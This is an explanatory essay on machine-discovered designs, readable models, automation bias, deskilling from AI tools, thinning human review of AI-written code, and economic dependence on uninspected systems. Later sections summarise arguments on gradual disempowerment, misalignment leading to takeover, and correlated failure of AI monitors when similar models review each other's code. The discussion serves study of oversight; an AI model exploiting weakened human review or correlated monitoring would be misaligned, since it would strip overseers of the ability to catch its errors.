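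The experiment is also weak evidence. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. It had no control group of grandmasters who saw two sets of puzzles without studying the solutions in between, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the format. A correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose, and the experiment didn't test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

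The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues write that such concepts are hard to label "without oversimplifying them", and describe the one in the puzzle above roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. The grandmasters could tell the researchers what they thought AlphaZero was planning, and they appreciated the plans. But learning from a dozen examples takes great expertise, and a beginner shown the same positions would probably learn nothing.

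### Ideas from quantum optics

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games "a rare example" of machine-found strategies changing how people solve problems. Another example comes from physics, where Mario Krenn, then at the University of Vienna, wrote a program called Melvin. It combined lasers, crystals, mirrors and other optical parts and calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce.

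Krenn and his colleagues studied one of Melvin's solutions until they understood it, and in 2017 published the general idea as "entanglement by path identity". Two photons are entangled when measurements on them are linked in a way that no description of each photon separately can account for. A simple version of the method works as follows:

1. A weak laser shines through two crystals in a row. Occasionally, one of the crystals produces a pair of photons, both in a state we can call 0.
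2. A device between the crystals changes any photons from the first crystal to state 1.
3. Those photons then pass through the second crystal along exactly the paths that its own photons would take.

A pair that reaches the detectors is in state 1 if it came from the first crystal and in state 0 if it came from the second. Nothing in the experiment records which crystal it came from, so the photons are in a combination of the two possibilities:

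$$\frac{|00\rangle+|11\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

Neither crystal produces entangled photons by itself. The entanglement comes entirely from making the two origins impossible to distinguish.

The idea extends to more photons, and physicists can use it to design new experiments on paper without running Melvin again. They draw a dot for each path and a line for each crystal, joining the two paths its photons take. Finding one photon in every path requires a set of lines that touches each dot exactly once. If four dots and four lines form a square, there are two such sets: the top and bottom sides, or the left and right sides. If the top and bottom crystals produce photons in state 0 and the left and right crystals produce photons in state 1, the result is a combination of $|0000\rangle$ and $|1111\rangle$.

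Krenn's group later built the drawings into the search. Their program Theseus looks for a graph that produces the desired state, then deletes lines and readjusts the rest as long as the result still works. The final, smallest graph is much easier to interpret than the first one found.

In 2025, Krenn published new designs for gravitational-wave detectors with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari. These detectors split a laser beam, send the light along arms several kilometres long, and recombine it to measure tiny changes in distance. In simulation, the best of the new designs could observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the leading human designs could. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, that means seeing about 3.7 times as far. The researchers worked out the ideas behind some of the designs but not others, and released 50 of the designs as a public "zoo" to be studied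 further.

These designs have so far only been simulated, which weakens the evidence that they would work but makes them much easier to explain. A physicist can remove a mirror from the simulated detector and see exactly what changes. Thompson and Layzell couldn't do this with their circuit because their simulation of it never worked.

### Searching only among readable designs

Engineers can also make a search produce a readable design. Google did this when it had AlphaEvolve write a short program for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. Poor assignments can use up a machine's memory while much of its processor is still free, or the other way round, which wastes the leftover capacity.

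Novikov and colleagues give the rule that AlphaEvolve found. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score for that job is

$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to at least 2, and equal 2 only when $c=m$, so they favour machines on which the job would use the same share of both resources.

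Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so $c=0.5$, $m=0.25$ and the score is −3.25. A second has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so $c=m=0.5$ and the score is −3. The second machine gets the job because its score is higher, although the first has more free memory. On the first machine, the job would leave 24 gigabytes free with only 2 processors to use it.

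Anyone who reads the formula can also see where it would fail. It is undefined for a job that needs no memory, because $c/m$ would divide by zero. It also tends to spread jobs across the emptiest machines, which might leave no room for a very large job later. But the formula doesn't show why these four equally weighted terms suit Google so well. The search fitted the rule to Google's own jobs and machines, so another company would have to test it again.

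Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then introduced it in all its data centres. According to later measurements, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A poor choice of machine can waste capacity, but the rule can't send a job to a machine unable to run it, because the scheduler has already excluded those machines.

The alternative was a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would choose the machine. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If so, Google gave up no performance by choosing the readable rule. But the company hasn't published the neural policy's results, so outsiders can't tell how much effort went into making it work.

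A search can also include readability in its objective, for example by maximising $f(x)-\lambda L(x)$, where $f$ is performance, $L$ is the length of the program in lines and $\lambda$ is the performance we would give up to make it one line shorter. AlphaEvolve's users can have a language model grade each program for simplicity and count the grade towards the program's score. A familiar language also helps. When AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips by removing some unnecessary bits, it wrote the change in the language that chip designers already use, so they could check it themselves.

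Although a program is text, someone may understand every line of a long one without seeing why the whole program works.

### Do readable models cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019. Writing about predictions that affect people's lives, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, she argued that more accurate models don't have to be harder to understand. She found that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and number of previous offences.

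Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. A model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. A defendant can check whether the court has the facts used by these rules right, which is much harder with COMPAS because its formula is secret and uses many more facts.

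Rudin also objects to explaining a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its predictions. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the simple model's explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are. A simple model that agreed in every case could replace the complicated one.

She expects good readable models to exist because many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well, and among so many, some are likely to be simple. The same reasoning applies to the 1.1 trillion versions of the board with forty spots for metal. If one version in a million is nearly as good as the best, there are about 1.1 million good ones. Even if only one version in 100,000 is simple enough to understand, we would expect about 11 designs to be both good and understandable.

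However, this assumes that being understandable is unrelated to being good. That may be roughly true of predicting arrests, where much of the outcome is unpredictable, so extra complexity can capture little more. But if the best radio chip layouts perform well because every piece of metal affects every other, the assumption may be false for them and the 11 designs might not exist. Rudin's evidence also comes mostly from tables of facts, while neural networks have their clearest advantage with images, sound and text. She replies that researchers can build more readable networks for images too, though it is difficult to judge whether those networks' explanations are accurate.

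Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, raised a different objection in 2020. He asked people to imagine choosing between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate that couldn't explain how it worked. Most patients would probably want the better odds. But Rudin argues that we should first look for a readable system that also cures 90%, and Hinton's example assumes that there isn't one. Rudin acknowledges that the best readable model can be harder to compute than an unreadable one.

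Readable models can be inspected, but it is also unclear how much this helps the people who use them. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

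### Which designs can people explain?

Designs are easiest to explain when an expert could have produced them. Jason Lohn, who worked on NASA's evolved antennas, said in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that a number of algorithms had produced designs other inventors had already patented. Those inventors had already explained how the designs worked. OpenAI's circuit improvements seem similar, since the company says its experts had often thought of them already.

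An unfamiliar design is much easier to explain if people can simulate it accurately and take it apart piece by piece. Even then, the difficulty depends on how many parts act together. Thompson's circuit had 32 working cells, which make 496 pairs. At five seconds a test, disabling every pair would take about 41 minutes, but disabling every possible combination would take about 680 years. Researchers can therefore find effects that involve one or two parts almost automatically, but they need a good idea of what to look for when twenty parts work together. This is why Princeton's radio chips are hard to explain, even though engineers can simulate them well.

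Removing unnecessary parts makes a design easier to understand, and a program can do much of this, as in Thompson's experiment and Krenn's graphs. Specialists then have to do the rest, which is slow. Thompson spent almost no time on the search, but analysing the result took two researchers and a wide range of laboratory tests. It took a research team to extract AlphaZero's concepts and some of the world's best players to learn them.

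Whether a design is worth explaining depends on how widely people can use the explanation. Krenn's group studied one strange arrangement of crystals and gained a method for designing many others. Explaining a single antenna might teach engineers only about that antenna, and a company that can confirm by measurement that it works has little reason to pay for an explanation. Many searched designs may therefore stay unexplained because nobody has enough reason to study them.

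## Do people stop checking systems that usually work?

People often check a system less once it has proved reliable, which is sometimes reasonable. Experiments show fairly clearly that experts accept wrong suggestions from a machine they trust. The evidence that they also lose skill is more mixed. At one software company where AI tools doubled each developer's output, the number of code changes no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, and nobody yet knows how much harm that did.

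### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can, which usually leaves the operators to watch the system and take over when it fails.

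Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. After years of watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She also has to step in when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, and she knows less about the current state of the plant than someone who has been running it. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

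Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for operators to judge whether a computer's decisions are right when the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

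In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day still worked well partly because former manual operators supervised them. The next generation of operators would never have run a plant by hand. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

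Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and some of it doesn't apply to designs found by search. An engineer reviewing a circuit can take a break, while a plant operator may have seconds to respond. People also don't always leave a working system alone. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched to manual control on night shifts when no managers were there. But an engineer who reviews a machine's designs still has to judge the work of something that may be better at design than she is, and she may get less and less practice at designing.

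### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists, who used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

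| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how many they would have misjudged without one. The most experienced group also had only five radiologists.

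*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called the scans with these false alarms normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

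The experts resisted the false alarms in the aneurysm test but often followed the wrong ratings in the mammography test. Both tests had so few experts that the difference may be chance, or it may be easier to dismiss a mark on a scan than to disagree with a rating. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both automation bias and the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from an algorithm.

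Deferring to a machine can be reasonable. Suppose a reader is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a machine is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 23% of cases, with the machine right in 19% of all cases and the reader right in 4%. A reader with no other information should therefore side with the machine every time. She will then be right 95% of the time, but she will never catch the machine's errors. To be useful as a check, she needs a way to tell when the machine is the one that is wrong, such as an understanding of why it reached its answer.

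### When checking stops being worthwhile

Let $p$ be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error, $d$ the chance that a check finds it, $L$ the cost of missing it and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,L>c$$

Suppose it takes 20 minutes to review a change to a program, reviewers catch half of all serious errors, and each error they miss leads to 40 hours of work. Reviewing saves time if more than one change in 60 contains a serious error. If better tools reduce the error rate from one in 20 to one in 100, a company saves time by no longer reviewing changes. Someone who stops checking a reliable system may therefore be making a good decision.

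The calculation is much less reassuring when a rare error could be disastrous. After 1,000 changes without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If a disaster wasted 40,000 hours, that rate would waste an average of 120 hours per change, enough to justify far more than a 20-minute review. The superhuman Go programs that lost to an amateur had also won an enormous number of games before anyone found their weakness.

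If Bainbridge is right, $d$ also falls as people check less. If a company stops reviewing because errors are rare, and errors later become more common, its reviewers may no longer catch half of them.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now have AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors' performance without AI changed after four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others.

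The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

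But the study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other differences could still explain it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the season or a change in the mix of patients might be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

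The number of more dangerous growths found hardly changed. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. Both are too rare for the study to detect a modest change, but the doctors may have been missing mainly less serious growths.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial and didn't find it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant. The seven inexperienced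 doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Afterwards, their results were no better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

This trial was planned in advance and included more than three times as many examinations as the Polish comparison, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a doctor out of practice may be most likely to miss. Together, the two studies make a large loss of skill in colonoscopy less likely than the Polish results alone suggested.

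### Learning to program with an assistant

Bainbridge worried that the next generation, starting with automation, might never acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library that helps Python programs do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

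The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper reports 17%). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written programs most needs. Programmers without the assistant had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either, although everyone with it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it didn't.

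Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
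| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who tried to understand the code learned much more than those who left the work to the assistant. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the curious ones might have done well anyway. The quiz also came straight after a single short session in which everyone had been told to work as fast as possible. A programmer who uses Trio for months may eventually learn it with or without an assistant.

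Larger and longer studies have found similar patterns but can't establish cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among members of teams for elite competitions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. This may be because those who were struggling asked for more help.

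### Twice as many changes to review

People can also stop checking because there is too much to check. Programmers usually change a shared program by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it is merged. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

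By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The number of developers had grown too, so the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. The last column of this table combines the growth in volume with the shares that He and colleagues report:

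| Pull requests | Share before | Share at the end | Number at the end for every 100 pull requests before |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 65 |
| Not reviewed by anyone | 11% | 32% | 99 |

People at the company were therefore reviewing more than ever and writing more reviews with comments. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew from 11 to about 99 for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, so AI must have reviewed at least half of the changes that no person reviewed.

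Review became thinner across the company because there were so many more changes of every kind, not simply because people lost interest. Late in the study, the company also deliberately began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers didn't neglect AI-written code in particular. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

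Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests written by four out of five AI agents received more comments on average than those written by people, although they were merged faster.

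*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Review was rarest for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, whose rate fell below 30%. But only about half of their work was reviewed in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so they were already working with less supervision.

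Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much of that code engineers read before approving it.

### Do flat revert rates show that the code is sound?

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that received a written comment from a reviewer halved, with no apparent loss of quality. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat.

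But a faulty change leads to a revert only if someone notices the fault and responds by undoing the change. If $b$ is the share of changes with a fault, $n$ the chance that someone notices it, and $u$ the chance that they undo the change instead of repairing it, then the revert rate is

$$r=b\,n\,u$$

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, people notice half of the faulty ones, and they undo half of those they notice. The revert rate is then 1%. If the share of faulty changes rises to 6% but people undo only a third of those they notice, the rate is still 1%. People could easily start undoing a smaller share when AI makes it quick to write a repair instead. Less checking could also lower the share of faults people notice, though crashes and customer complaints would still reveal many.

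If developers were repairing more faults instead of undoing changes, we would expect more bug fixes. He et al. found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes were for new faults or for old ones, since AI may have helped developers work through a backlog. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code, which is evidence against new faults. But that test misses faults that someone else fixes or that take longer to appear.

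The flat revert rate is decent evidence that quality didn't collapse, but weak evidence that the code was as good as before. He and colleagues say that the measure misses defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code later. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers thoroughly review a random sample of the changes nobody read.

### When less checking does no harm

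Sometimes people check less and get better results. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, published in 2025, software sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist instead of two could read most of them. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than with the usual method. The trial's organisers decided in advance which checks to drop and compared the results with a control group. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

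AI also helps in colonoscopy while it is switched on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* also reports that doctors find more growths with AI, but that many of the extra ones are tiny and nobody has yet shown a reduction in deaths. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the trials might exaggerate the benefit if using AI had made doctors worse when they worked without it. If those doctors' detection rate without AI had fallen by 6 points, as in Poland, the real gain would be only about 2 points.

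Having a person check a machine's work can make the results worse if the machine is clearly better at the task. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do best where people alone had been better than the AI.

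Losing some skills may not matter. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might inspect more of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this with calculators and autopilots, and say it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is unavailable or wrong.

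The letter offers no data for this, and autopilots are an awkward example. In their reply, the Polish researchers cite evidence that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. But flying has become much safer as autopilots have spread, and airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Calculators are a better example, because someone who has forgotten long division can still see that 48 times 52 shouldn't come to 250,000.

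Programmers have almost entirely stopped checking the machine instructions that compilers produce from their code. This rarely causes trouble, partly because specialists still understand compilers and partly because so many people use the same ones that serious faults tend to be found. A program that an AI wrote last week for a single company has not been tested by such wide use.

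## Could an economy come to depend on systems that no one inspects?

Parts of an economy could come to depend on systems that no one inspects, and banks already rely on old software that few people understand. Nobody has shown that learned designs have produced the same problem on a large scale. The argument that they will has five steps:

1. Systems that no one inspects perform better than systems that people take the time to inspect.
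2. Competition forces other firms to adopt them.
3. Firms build further systems on top of them.
4. People lose the knowledge they would need to replace them.
5. When a fault appears, nobody can diagnose it or withdraw the system.

Any of these could be false. Suppose each has a 70% chance of holding in a given industry, provided the earlier ones hold. All five then hold with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%. But if 20 industries each independently had a 17% chance, the chance that at least one became dependent would be over 97%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the argument is much more believable for at least one industry than for a whole economy.

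Systems that are hard to explain outperform readable ones only in some fields. Princeton's radio chips reportedly beat conventional ones, and people struggle to explain them. But Google chose a readable rule over a neural network for its data centres, partly because the rule performed better.

### Wiener and Samuel

People worried about faults that nobody can diagnose long before modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed programs that learned checkers by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. He argued that such programming can "remove from the mind of the designer and operator an effective understanding" of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

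Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. If a bottle factory's program aims only to maximize production, for example, the owner can switch it off at any time, but unsold bottles could bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the journal *Science* a few months later. Today in Science History quotes him as saying that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer chose.

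Wiener and Samuel could both be right. Samuel's program did only what its instructions implied, but he could write them without knowing which moves they would lead to. And people can depend too heavily on a machine that has no will, like the one in the bottle factory. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

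### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) uses the title phrase for what people accumulate when they use answers that work without knowing why. Medicine has a lot of this debt. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. According to the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, its mechanism is still unknown. Zittrain thinks it would be silly to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works, so he wants people to keep track of intellectual debt rather than avoid it altogether.

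He gives three reasons to worry about it. People who don't know why a system works can't easily predict how it will handle unusual situations, as KataGo's developers discovered. Companies may be content with answers and never publish enough for researchers to look for explanations. And systems that work well separately can interact badly.

His example of a bad interaction involves two very simple systems. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon offering used copies of a textbook about flies for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. Every day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each day therefore multiplied both prices by

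$$0.9983\times1.27059\approx1.268$$

At that rate, a price doubles about every three days, and the $2.1 million copy would cost over $22 million ten days later. Each pricing rule is simple and would be reasonable if the other seller kept its price fixed. The problem was visible only to someone who looked at both rules together, and neither seller was responsible for doing that.

Banks show how people can lose the knowledge they need to replace a system. Zittrain writes that their core systems still process trillions of dollars using COBOL, a programming language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach. Banks have since connected these systems to websites, phone apps and other banks. When the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine update to its payment software in 2012, millions of customers couldn't withdraw money or make payments, and the problems lasted for days.

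But banks can escape this kind of dependence. Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its old system, though Zittrain says such projects have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The knowledge in the old system could be recovered because a patient programmer can still read COBOL. A bank that wanted to replace a neural network would have only a very long list of numbers to read. It could train a new network on the old one's decisions, but the new network might also copy the old one's mistakes.

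### Do competitors have to follow?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies with strict human oversight will lose out to those that let AI systems make more decisions. They also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. If so, people could start losing the knowledge to do a job before anyone has automated it.

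A firm can gain from using a system without inspecting it even when society as a whole loses. Let $g$ be the firm's annual gain from doing so, $r$ the annual cost to the firm of faults in the system, and $e$ the annual cost of those faults to everyone else. The firm benefits if $g>r$, but society benefits only if $g>r+e$. If the gain is £10 million and faults cost the firm £4 million and everyone else £20 million, the firm is £6 million better off and society is £14 million worse off.

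Competition makes it costly for firms to keep inspecting their systems, but not impossible. The pressure to stop depends on the industry. A supermarket with a 2% profit margin can't ignore a competitor that has cut its costs by 1%, while a software company with a 30% margin can. A regulator can also remove the disadvantage of inspecting by requiring every firm to do it, at least where firms don't compete with others abroad.

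Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work and spending. Workers receive about 60% of America's national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Someone can reliably buy coffee because she has wages to spend and other people are paid to grow, ship and serve it. If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people.

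That could happen even if experts inspected every system, so it is a different problem from unexamined dependence, and a more disputed one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical review, replies that people would still own the companies and machines, so the income would go to them. The reviewer thinks the most convincing versions of the argument involve either AI systems with the wrong goals or a few people taking power from everyone else.

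In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors answers that owning something helps only while a state enforces the owner's rights. He adds that someone can hold power formally without having it in practice. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, for example, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter points out that kings mostly lost their power through wars and revolutions, which were not subtle.

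Other critics question the assumptions behind the debate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, a homeowner with a thermostat controls the temperature without knowing when the boiler will switch on.

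The reviewer also suggests that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear. This is a good reason for optimism if small failures come first and people learn from them. But in *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) worries that if people become good at fixing small failures quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to spend a lot of money on reducing their dependence.

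### When everyone fails on the same day

Suppose ten firms use ten independent systems, and each system fails on 1% of days. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is

$$0.01^{10}=10^{-20}$$

If ten firms use separate systems that each fail independently on 1% of days, we would expect to wait about 20 million times the age of the universe for a day when all ten fail. If they share one system, they all fail together on 1% of days, or roughly once every three months. Both cases average one firm failure every ten days, so a firm that looks only at its own record would see no difference.

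Even a small shared component can make all the firms fail at once. Suppose the ten firms have separate systems that each fail independently on 0.9% of days, but all rely on one data centre that fails on 0.1% of days. All ten will then fail together about once every three years.

Joint failures are often worse than the same number of separate ones, because customers of a failed bank can't switch to another if every bank has failed. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of firms that fail on the same day, so ten failures together do 100 times as much harm as one. The shared system then does about nine times as much harm on average as the independent ones. The two would do equal harm if the shared system failed on only 0.11% of days instead of 1%.

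A shared system might be more reliable. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agrees with an audience member that people are more likely to understand AI systems if there are fewer of them and more people work on each. This has worked well for compilers, but firms benefit only if someone does the extra work.

The same arithmetic applies to safety measures. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that several layers of protection against AI failures work well only if they don't tend to fail together. A company that has one language model write its code and a similar model review it may have much less protection than it thinks.

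A shared system can also make a whole market worse off without breaking down. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in 2021 with a model of firms hiring from the same group of applicants. In a simplified version of the model, one applicant is outstanding and many others are ordinary. An algorithm available to both firms ranks the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time and far down the list otherwise. Each firm also has its own recruiter, who ranks her first 50% of the time, independently of the other recruiter. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

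| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 35% | 52.5% |
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 32.5% | 37.5% |

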